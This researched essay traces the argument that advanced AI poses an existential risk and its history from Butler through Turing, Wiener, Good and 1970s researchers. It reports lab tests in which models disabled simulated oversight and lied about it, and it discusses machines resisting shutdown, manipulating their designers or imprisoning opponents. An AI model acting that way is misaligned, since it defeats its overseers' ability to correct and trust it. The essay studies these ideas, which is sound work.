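# Whether AI existential risk has become a mainstream concern, and how it came to be recognised

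## What AI existential risk means, and what would count as mainstream

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction, or damage humanity's prospects as permanently and severely as extinction would. The English writer Samuel Butler published a version of this worry in 1863, and pioneers of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener discussed it in the mid-twentieth century. It remained a minority interest for decades afterwards. In 2023 prominent AI researchers and technology executives signed a public statement about it, and by the autumn of 2026 television news was covering it.

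Whether that makes it a mainstream concern depends on what exactly people are agreeing to, and on how one measures agreement.

### Extinction, disempowerment, loss of control and misuse

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which describes it as a risk that threatens either to end Earth-born intelligent life too early or to drastically and permanently destroy its potential. Human extinction is one of the paper's four classes of existential risk. In the other three, people survive but never reach the technology they could have had, reach it in an irreparably bad form, or reach it and later ruin what they gained.

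Bostrom groups permanent collapse and tyranny with extinction, even if people survive them, because they too could forfeit much of humanity's future. He starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone also prevents all later lives. Most people think the reverse. Bostrom calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length lie ahead. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation.

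People will find the arithmetic persuasive only if they count the absence of future lives as a loss. The philosopher Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that under some ethical theories, it may not be one. Someone who holds such a theory may not see early extinction as an enormous harm but may still dread a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

After extinction, the AI outcome that writers discuss most is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any real say over their future. Writers define existential risk differently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* counts extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a world in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a world in which AI systems hold political power but let people run their private lives. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues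 (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, prefer to keep the term mainly for extinction, since the public debate is mostly about that. Surveys that use different definitions of "existential risk" can therefore produce different percentages even if their respondents agree about the likely outcomes.

Extinction and disempowerment are outcomes, and loss of control is one way they could come about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Such an event could be far less severe than human extinction.

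The other route is misuse, in which an AI system follows the instructions of someone who wants to do something terrible. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers took an AI system built to find medicines and had it generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons. Engineered diseases raise the same worry. The two routes can also combine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the case of people deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system that nobody can then recall.

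The process also does not have to be sudden. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an open takeover with a slow build-up of smaller harms that weakens economies and political systems until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. People who have the slow version in mind may reject every film-like scenario put to them and still be worried about existential risk.

### The argument in four steps

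Most of the fear of losing control of AI rests on one argument, which writers divide into premises in different ways. Cappelen and colleagues use two. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, opens with a version close to the following one.

1. Machines may come to surpass humans at nearly all intellectual work.
2. Their goals may differ from what people want.
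3. Capable agents tend to resist correction and gather resources, whatever their goals.
4. Humans may then lose control for good.

A superintelligence would be a machine that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. One proposed path to it is an intelligence explosion, in which machines become good enough at designing machines that each generation speeds up the design of the next. The argument that AI poses an existential risk does not depend on either. Cappelen and colleagues note that millions of human-level systems, running much of the economy and many weapons, might be dangerous enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

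A machine can end up with the wrong goal because people have to give it a measurable stand-in for what they want. Researchers call this error goal misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made a system better at convincing evaluators that its answers were right, but did not make the answers more accurate. A machine can also learn the wrong goal when the instruction was fine. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Greater intelligence would not necessarily fix either problem. In Bostrom's view, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal (summarised in Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, 2023).

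Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to resist being switched off and to acquire resources. A system that is switched off cannot finish its task, whether that is proving theorems or selling shoes, and more money, more computing power and fewer interruptions help with nearly any task. An agent that plans well could therefore come to protect itself and accumulate resources without malice or anything like a wish to live.

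The last step differs from an ordinary industrial accident because the system that has gone wrong works against the repair. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares it with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. Human choices also matter, because a system with no access to money, networks or other computers has far less opportunity to do harm than one that runs a power grid.

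Someone can find all four steps plausible and still think catastrophe unlikely. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises about the years to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones held. He put 65 per cent on suitably powerful planning systems becoming feasible, 80 per cent on strong incentives to build them, and 40 per cent on safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. He then put 65 per cent on some of them seeking power in very damaging ways, 40 per cent on this growing into the disempowerment of nearly everyone, and 95 per cent on that outcome being an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. A year later he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

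Critics most often reject instrumental convergence, or at least the strong form that the argument needs. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help with most goals, that most intelligent agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He observes that money helps with most human goals, yet few people rob banks, because they also care about other things. A proponent has to show that AI systems would care so little about other things that they would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power.

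The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours in order to run trials. Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. A chat answer is weak evidence of how an agent with real power would behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. But researchers had instructed those models to put the goal first, and disabling simulated oversight is far less extreme than the catastrophic ambition that Thorstad wants proponents to demonstrate.

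A blunter form of the objection is that AI will be a tool with no goals of its own to defend. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Other sceptics doubt that machines will ever become capable enough, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

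### Four meanings of "mainstream"

A concern can be mainstream in at least four ways, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Meaning | The question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Do people think the risk is real? | Surveys that ask for agreement or a probability |
| Priority | Do they rank it high among other problems? | Ranking questions, or open questions about what worries people most |
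| Endorsement | Do respected figures say so in public? | Signed statements, speeches, testimony |
| Institutional action | Do governments, companies and universities act on it? | Laws, budgets, staff, treaties |

Belief is the easiest sign of mainstream concern to find, but also the easiest to overinterpret, because someone who thinks AI has a one in a thousand chance of ending humanity and someone who thinks AI is nearly certain to do so can both tick "yes, this is a real risk".

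Whether people treat a risk as a priority is a harder test of whether concern about it is mainstream. Imagine a town of 1,000 adults below an old dam. A pollster asks whether the dam could fail one day, and 800 say yes. The next week, the pollster asks the same people to name the town's most serious problem. Rents come first, then the closure of the clinic, and 15 people name the dam. A headline could accurately report either that four in five adults think the dam could fail or that fewer than one in fifty call it the town's main problem. The second poll measures salience, meaning how readily people name an issue without a prompt or put it above others.

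People who work on AI show a similar pattern. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 42 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence (which he defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists) was too far away to be worth worrying about. Those shares add up to 119 per cent, so at least about 19 per cent of respondents must have agreed with both.

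One of the most common public objections to the subject is also about priority. It is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and money away from harms that AI does now, such as misinformation, invasions of privacy and biased decisions. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument. How people rank the risk depends on their values as well as their forecasts. A person can make this objection and still accept that the long-term risk exists, and someone who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic can put AI at the top of the list even at a probability so low that others would treat it as zero.

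The best-known endorsement of the concern is the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Its single sentence holds that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside" dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories therefore endorsed a claim about priority as well as about the reality of the risk. Signatures are a poor substitute for a survey because signatories select themselves, and a missing name may belong to an opponent, to someone who disliked the wording or to someone who never opened the email. A list of eminent names does show that scientists are no longer dismissed as cranks for holding the view in public.

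Institutions can act on AI existential risk without much belief in it. Thorstad, who rejects the central argument, lists government institutes, company teams, grantmakers and university centres that put serious resources into the problem, but their motives are hard to judge from outside. A government institute that tests whether AI models can help with hacking or biological weapons would have plenty to do even if none of its staff expected machines to escape human control. Conversely, a parliament full of worried members may pass no laws.

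### Independent discovery

Counting believers raises a further problem, because some of them may have adopted the belief from others. Independent discovery means reaching a conclusion without learning it from people who already held it. The standard example is calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each developed in the seventeenth century.

Suppose ten people tell a traveller that a bridge is unsafe. If each of them inspected it separately, all ten inspections would have to be wrong for the bridge to be sound. If only one inspected it and told the other nine, a single mistake could account for all ten warnings. The traveller hears the same ten warnings in both cases. Probability theory can quantify the difference in the strength of the evidence, which depends on how likely each person was to conclude that the bridge was unsafe if it were sound.

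Real cases are usually less clear-cut. A scientist who reads the argument in a book and works through each step has done more than repeat it, but is still following the book's selection of steps, which may omit the best objection. People who have never met can still share a source, such as a novel, a teacher or an assumption that everyone in their field makes. Historians can rely on dates, letters and citations, but a missing citation proves little because writers forget what they have read.

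In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball bases much of his case against the concern on its origins. He argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, drawing on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and that journalists have asked too little about where the warnings came from. If he is right, a thousand worried employees of AI companies could represent only a handful of independent judgements. The industry cannot have invented the idea, since Butler, Turing and Wiener all wrote about it before there was an AI industry. But the industry may still be the reason so many people now hold it, and testing that means finding out who had read whom.

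## The first arguments that machines could displace humanity, 1863 to 1965

Between 1863 and 1965, writers and scientists gave four reasons to think that machines might displace humanity. Butler thought that machines were evolving faster than people. Turing expected that machines able to learn would outstrip us. Wiener feared that a fast machine would carry out the wrong purpose before anyone could stop it, and the statistician I. J. Good thought that clever machines would design cleverer ones. The arguments rest on different premises, so a person can reject one and accept the rest, and not all of them involve human extinction.

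### Butler and the rival species

On 13 June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed "Darwin Among the Machines" and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Butler, whose *Canterbury Pieces* reprints it. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, Butler got a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived in New Zealand. In the letter he applied Darwin's reasoning to machines.

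Butler compares the lever with the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, and remarks that machines have advanced at enormous speed while animals and plants have barely changed. People select machines by building and copying the ones that serve them, so usefulness to humans plays the role that natural selection plays for animals. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expects this power to serve machines as intellect has served humans. He concludes that, given enough time, humans will be the inferior race.

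Butler predicted what would now be called permanent disempowerment, though of a comfortable kind, rather than extinction. People would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably live better than they do now, because the machines would need humans to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. That need would protect people only until machines could reproduce on their own, and Butler noted that people were already using machinery to make machinery.

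His remedy was to destroy every machine at once in a "war to the death." If readers replied that this was impossible, he added, that would only prove their servitude had already begun.

It is hard to know how much of this Butler meant. In the letter he jokes about the "fertile union between two steam engines" and closes by offering the subject, free of charge, to the members of the Philosophical Society. Two years later the *Press* printed another of his pieces, which opens with a glass of hot whisky and describes tools as extra limbs that people have added to their bodies. That is hard to reconcile with the idea of machines as a rival species, so he seems to have been trying out ideas rather than defending a settled view. He later used the machine theme in his novel *Erewhon*.

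Butler's point about dependence holds up despite the jokes. It requires only that people keep choosing more capable machines until they can't live without them, even if the machines aren't intelligent and don't want anything. Its weakness is that we might expect people who select machines for usefulness to end up with obedient ones, as breeders did with dogs. Butler answered that more and more men already spent their lives tending machines, even if they were supposed to be the masters.

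Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot", goes further than Butler did by depicting a revolt, which Butler's machines did not need in order to win. The robots grow in power and intelligence and kill everyone except one man, according to the plot summary in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the danger.

### Turing and machines that learn

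By 1951 electronic computers existed, and whether a machine could think had become a practical question. Turing (1951) put his case in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. The regular panellists included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

Turing argued that a machine could learn from experience, much as a pupil does. Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He thought that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should therefore expect machines to take over at some point.

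Turing's "therefore" leaves out the middle two of the four steps in the modern argument. He includes the first, that machines may surpass us, and the last, that we may lose control. But he doesn't explain why machines would want anything different from what we want, or why intelligence would give them power when many intelligent people have none.

He also offered no remedy. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning from the same year, in which Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments". Even then, he said, we should "as a species, feel greatly humbled". He called this a new danger that could give us anxiety, but in that passage he dwelt on the injury to human pride.

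He may also have been partly joking. His friend and student Robin Gandy remembered him reading aloud from his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". This is weak evidence that he was joking about the warnings, because that paper is a different text, about whether machines can think, and people often laugh at their own provocations while meaning them. In passages that Burden and colleagues quote from the paper, Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views and defended conjecture as a guide to useful research.

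Turing's contemporaries mostly argued about whether intelligent machines were possible. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) recalled that most scientists of the time had said they were not, and that people at computing meetings liked to repeat that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, except when it goes wrong. Good thought Turing's 1950 paper had probably encouraged programmers to try to build machines that learn, but he didn't mention Turing's prediction about machines taking control.

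### Wiener and the purpose put into the machine

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he lectured to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago, and *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began the paper by arguing against the idea that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

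Wiener's evidence came from programs that played checkers (draughts). The simplest kind gives numerical weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, then picks the move with the highest total. A learning version also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to fit those that were won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, these programs could beat the person who had written them. The programmer had chosen the factors but not the strategy, and might not understand it until long after the game.

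That delay is central to Wiener's argument, which requires only that a machine act faster than people can follow, not that it be more intelligent than they are. He compares the machine's owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Similarly, an off switch is little use to people who don't know when to press it.

Wiener's second premise is that people don't fully tell machines what they want. If a machine did what its owner wanted, its speed alone would do no harm. Wiener imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He also retells W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener concludes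 that if we can't interfere once the machine has started, we had better be sure we have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener extends his argument from a bankrupt bottle-maker to the end of humanity by imagining a machine that decides when to press the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to train it would probably have wiped out humanity already, so its makers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while the country was destroyed. In this extreme case of goal misspecification, the machine would cause the disaster by doing what its training rewarded, without rebelling.

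The novelist Jack Williamson had told a similar story in *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which machines built to serve people and guard them from harm interfere with every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. Wiener had used the tale of the monkey's paw in a 1949 essay for the *New York Times*, which never ran it. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he wrote there that machines would do what we ask rather than what we ought to ask.

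Wiener makes another argument in the *Science* essay, which is easier to attack. He writes that we want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". As machines improve, he argues, the dominance that Butler foresaw comes nearer. This sounds like a claim about machines that have minds of their own, unlike the bottle factory.

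Wiener asked that people's understanding of machines keep pace with the machines' performance, but he did not ask anyone to destroy machines or stop building them. He warned scientists against the "naive assumption" that rushing ahead with new powers is always for the better.

The best-known reply came from Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that beat him. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote in *Science* that September (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's rules.

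Samuel's argument is a fair answer to the comparison with slaves, but a much weaker answer to the bottle factory example, in which every instruction came from the owner and the result still ruined him. Samuel's mention of "subsidiary intentions" even supports part of Wiener's case, because a programmer who sets a goal and some rules may not foresee every intermediate aim that follows from them.

Samuel still disagreed with such warnings in 1962, when the abstract of his *Artificial Intelligence* called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981) comments on a paper Wiener wrote in 1952. Samuel contrasts the paper's calm with Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and judges those fears largely unjustified. But the 1952 passage he quotes already traces the danger of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings",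 which is roughly the moral of the bottle factory. Wiener had instead changed his mind about how much machines could do. In 1952 he thought they would always be far simpler than a brain, and by 1959 he was citing programs that beat their own makers at checkers.

### Von Neumann, Good and the intelligence explosion

A factory is normally more complicated than what it makes. In a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that this holds for machines that build other machines only below a certain level of complexity. Above that level, machines could reproduce themselves or build something more advanced. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Muehlhauser quotes, he said that this process could become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself.

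These passages concern what is possible in principle, and von Neumann gives no warning or conclusion in them about what would happen to people. But he did remove an objection, since anyone who believed that a machine must always be inferior to its maker now needed a better reason.

I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, wrote about extinction more plainly than Butler or Turing had. In a 1959 research report for IBM, he wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could put it to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would then follow, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. He named two possible endings, "a Utopia" and "the extermination of the human race". He thought the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

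His 1962 essay describes how people might get there. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a human baby would cost many times more, but matching the baby Isaac Newton would add only a small percentage to that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The explosive development he had in mind was progress "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

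The version that later writers quote is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It can be set out as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
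4. **Those machines could design better ones again, with gains large enough and fast enough to make an "intelligence explosion".**
5. Human intelligence would then be left far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The argument depends most on step 4, but step 3 looks odd at first, since it is not obvious that anything can design something cleverer than itself. Chalmers (2010) explains the reasoning in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the argument. People designed the first machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine. Chalmers calls the move from machines that exceed human intelligence to machines that far exceed it the key claim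 of the intelligence explosion.

A sequence of ever better machines need not lead to an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 for ability and designs one that scores 110. If every generation improves on the last by the same 10 per cent, the tenth machine after the first scores about 259, and the scores keep climbing faster. But if each gain is half the size of the one before, the scores run 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, and never pass 120. Every machine designs a better one in both cases, as step 3 requires, but Good's step 4 holds only in the first, and he does not prove that the first case is the correct one. The calculation also assumes that one can measure intelligence and compare it across very different systems, which Chalmers says people might reasonably question.

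Good saw some of the difficulties. In the 1962 essay he acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it unlikely. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. The editor of the book containing the essay added a note saying that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make much progress on them. That objection applies even if machine intelligence has no ceiling, because a very intelligent machine may still have to wait for evidence.

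Samuel agreed with part of this. In 1964 he told *Fortune* that people would one day write programs that instructed a machine to design and build a second, more powerful machine. But he denied that machines would take control. He argued that people would first have to understand how the job was done, and that their growing understanding would keep them in charge. So he and Good disagreed about whether a machine can find out how to do something that its makers don't understand. Wiener had taken the checkers programs as a sign that it can, whereas Samuel attributed his own program's victories to its speed and perfect memory in applying methods that people already knew.

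Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and in 1962 he had guessed 1978. Both dates passed without such a machine, although his expectation that it would use vast artificial neural circuitry anticipated how engineers build today's leading systems. For safety, he suggested that there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. In 1970 he returned to the subject with more attention to safeguards.

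Self-improvement becomes dangerous when combined with Wiener's problem, that we may give the machine the wrong aim. A machine that became vastly more capable while sharing all our aims would be a blessing, so Good could write about extermination in 1959 and the survival of man in 1965 without contradicting himself. Each of the four arguments also fails for different reasons.

| Argument | What gives machines the upper hand | What would defeat it |
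|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary competition (Butler) | People keep choosing better machines and come to depend on them | People remain able to do without the machines, or breed them to stay obedient |
| Outstripping by learning (Turing) | Machines go on learning after people have reached their limits | Machine learning stalls below the human level, or cleverness does not bring control |
| Goal misspecification (Wiener) | A fast machine pursues a badly stated purpose | People state the purpose correctly, or notice the error in time |
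| Self-improvement (Good) | Machines design better machines | Each improvement is much harder to find than the last |

### Headlines and indifference

Newspapers reported Wiener's warning. Freethink reproduces clippings with headlines such as "Machines That Think Held Evil", and one in which IBM's experts promise that electronic brains are no threat. In an interview titled *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener whether computers might someday get the upper hand. He replied that there was "definitely" a danger if people were not realistic about them, and attributed the danger mainly to intellectual laziness.

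By 1964 the idea was familiar enough for the business magazine *Fortune* to publish a long article on it, *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). Burck sorted public fears of the computer into three. The first, unemployment, was the one that worried columnists. The other two were that computers would push people into a humiliating, inferior role and that people would let computers make decisions that people ought to make themselves. The opening lines mention extinction, alongside the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster, as an ancient dread that the computer had made more vivid.

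The researchers Burck described disagreed widely about what machines would be able to do. Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that computers would in many ways be smarter than people within thirty years. Samuel thought the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. The psychologist Ulric Neisser worried instead that computers had no emotions and pursued one aim at a time, which he considered harmless in technical work but dangerous when people used them for military, social or moral decisions. His fear of machines that thought too little like people was closer to Wiener's view than to Turing's.

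Burck also reported a recent warning in *Science* from David Johnson of the University of Washington and the Seattle psychologist Arthur Kobler, who feared that military computers would react too quickly for the people nominally in charge to make any judgement. Burck complained that their case came from "supposition and extrapolation" rather than experience, but granted that only a fool would ignore it. He reasoned that people were unlikely to make the mistake because they had heard the warning.

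Good's argument attracted far less attention. He wrote in the 1965 paper that it was curious how seldom anyone outside science fiction made the point about keeping such a machine under control. Chalmers found 45 years later that the article was largely unappreciated at the time, even though Good was an eminent academic, and that most of the later discussion had taken place outside universities.

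## Warnings while AI research fell short of its promises, 1966 to 1999

Good's 1965 paper didn't explain why people would hand power to a clever machine, or why they couldn't turn it off if it misbehaved. Writers had offered answers to both questions by 1970, and others kept adding to the case for concern until the 1990s. Hardly any AI researchers worked on the problem, although about half of those who answered a question about it in 1972 thought the risk of machines taking over was more than negligible.

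### Rival states and the off switch

Cecil Maxwell Cade thought that competition would lead governments to give up power to machines. In *Other Worlds Than Ours* (1966), which *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he reasoned that building a machine with superhuman thinking ability would take a major national effort, and that a government that had paid for one would want its help with the biggest decisions. Withholding information would make the machine's advice worse, but sharing everything would in effect let it run the country. A nation led by a superior intelligence would soon dominate its rivals, forcing them to choose between "mechanical ministers" of their own and foreign rule. Cade expected this to end in a single dictatorship over the whole Earth.

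This argument assumes that the machine's advice is far better than that of human ministers and that rival states will not agree to hold back. It does not require the machine to want power or misunderstand its orders. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, published in the same year, has a similar plot. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, American and Soviet supercomputers join forces, and people try too late to regain control.

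Wiener had warned that people might not know when to switch a fast machine off. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, added that a clever machine could stop them from doing so. It might begin by recommending that its operators be well-paid older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. It could then replace the operators with robots, and ridicule and eventually imprison or execute its opponents. People might well agree to the early steps, since good pay and experienced staff sound sensible. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on a machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians, because they could not rely on being able to switch it off. He assumed that the machine would try to stay on, and later writers tried to explain why using the idea of instrumental convergence.

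Good also argued that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the consequences would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too early to think about them. He proposed an association to work on the problem and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

He thought some outcomes would be worse than human extinction. If the machines that replaced people weren't conscious, he wrote, their society would carry on with nobody there to take an interest in it. He gave this "zombie world" a value of zero, and gave a negative value to societies in which a few people lived in pomp and most in misery.

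In *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), Julius Lukasiewicz repeated Good's claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and also raised the possibility that the machine would make humanity redundant. He added his own doubt that a "merely intelligent man" could predict the effects of such a machine at all, which counts against both confident reassurance and confident alarm.

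Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to settle the questions that the designer of an ethical machine might need answered. By 1982 Good was considering whether to build the ultraintelligent machine first and ask it for the answers. But people would have to trust the machine before they had those answers.

### What AI researchers thought in 1972

The nearest thing to Good's association was a five-day meeting in June 1972 at the Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. Donald Michie, who ran a machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, organised it with support from the Rockefeller Foundation. He had been a close friend of Good's at Bletchley Park, the wartime code-breaking centre, and included Good's 1965 paper in the conference material. Nine of the ten men who took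 part worked on computers, and the other was a banker.

Their list of risks included "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", city control networks that disregarded human values, cut-throat competition between countries, and the help that AI might give to "political megalomaniacs". In their conclusion, they called for no action and wrote that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

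John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name, was among those who wanted to wait. Powell reports that McCarthy expected AI to help people understand the consequences of different policies, so they could choose better once they had it. McCarthy also thought that giving a computer humanlike desires for freedom or power would take deliberate effort.

But McCarthy did see a danger in machines that improved themselves in ways their makers didn't understand. He reasoned that a machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button might find it easier to control the designer than to please him. He considered the attempts of the time too primitive to be dangerous, but preferred an approach he thought safer, which was to work out what intelligence is and program computers accordingly. Researchers later largely gave up that approach for neural networks, which learn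 from examples and rewards and led to today's systems.

Michie gave a questionnaire to the people at the villa, and later to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. He reported the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), published in *Nature*. One question concerned the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Of those who answered it, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

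The result is striking for 1972, but rough. Michie does not say how many people answered that question or how he chose the 67, and two people who both ticked "substantial" may have had very different probabilities in mind. The question was about takeover, which need not mean extinction. Most respondents also expected success in AI to enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy.

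Their forecasts help explain why so little followed, since a researcher could think the risk substantial and still leave it to the next generation. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the respondents split roughly evenly between expecting human-level intelligence in 20 years, in 50 years and later than that.

Powell doubts that the Serbelloni group sincerely thought it was too early to speculate. She points out that Michie's plans in 1971 dealt only with threats, and that benefits were added to the agenda while he was expecting a government-backed report that would damage his funding. Concern about funding fits Michie better than McCarthy, who argued for delay because he was optimistic about what AI would do.

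Michie was also the one who kept pursuing the subject, asking for £4,000 for a two-year study and planning a second conference on the Greek island of Spetsai for 1974, then 1975, then 1976. He never found enough money or participants to hold the conference.

### Careless design, and the case for going ahead

A few prominent researchers raised the danger in public. In December 1968, *Playboy* quoted Minsky in an article called *The Mind of the Machine*. He thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". He left open whether people could keep some sort of control, "assuming that we would want to".

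Sixteen years later he was more worried about mistakes. In the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's science fiction story *True Names*, Minsky (1984) warned that a tiny slip in designing very powerful machines could lead them to put their own goals before ours. He thought even machines with supposedly kind purposes might do this, and gave the robots of *With Folded Hands* as an example. Minsky, one of the founders of AI, now shared Wiener's worry about badly stated purposes.

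Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, emphasised how fast artificial intelligences could communicate. In Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think* (1979), he imagines two of them, Sam and George, standing side by side. A visitor knocks on Sam and asks what they are talking about. Before the visitor finishes the question, Sam has probably said more to George than all the people who ever lived have said. At that speed, nobody could supervise the pair by listening in.

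Hans Moravec, a roboticist, agreed that intelligent machines threatened human existence, but he wanted to build them anyway. In *Mind Children* (1988), which *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he argued that machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition. But he thought a culture that stood still would eventually fall to something else, such as a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expansion of the Sun. A bigger and more competent culture could detect and deal with such dangers, and one that grew fast enough would have "a finite chance of surviving forever".

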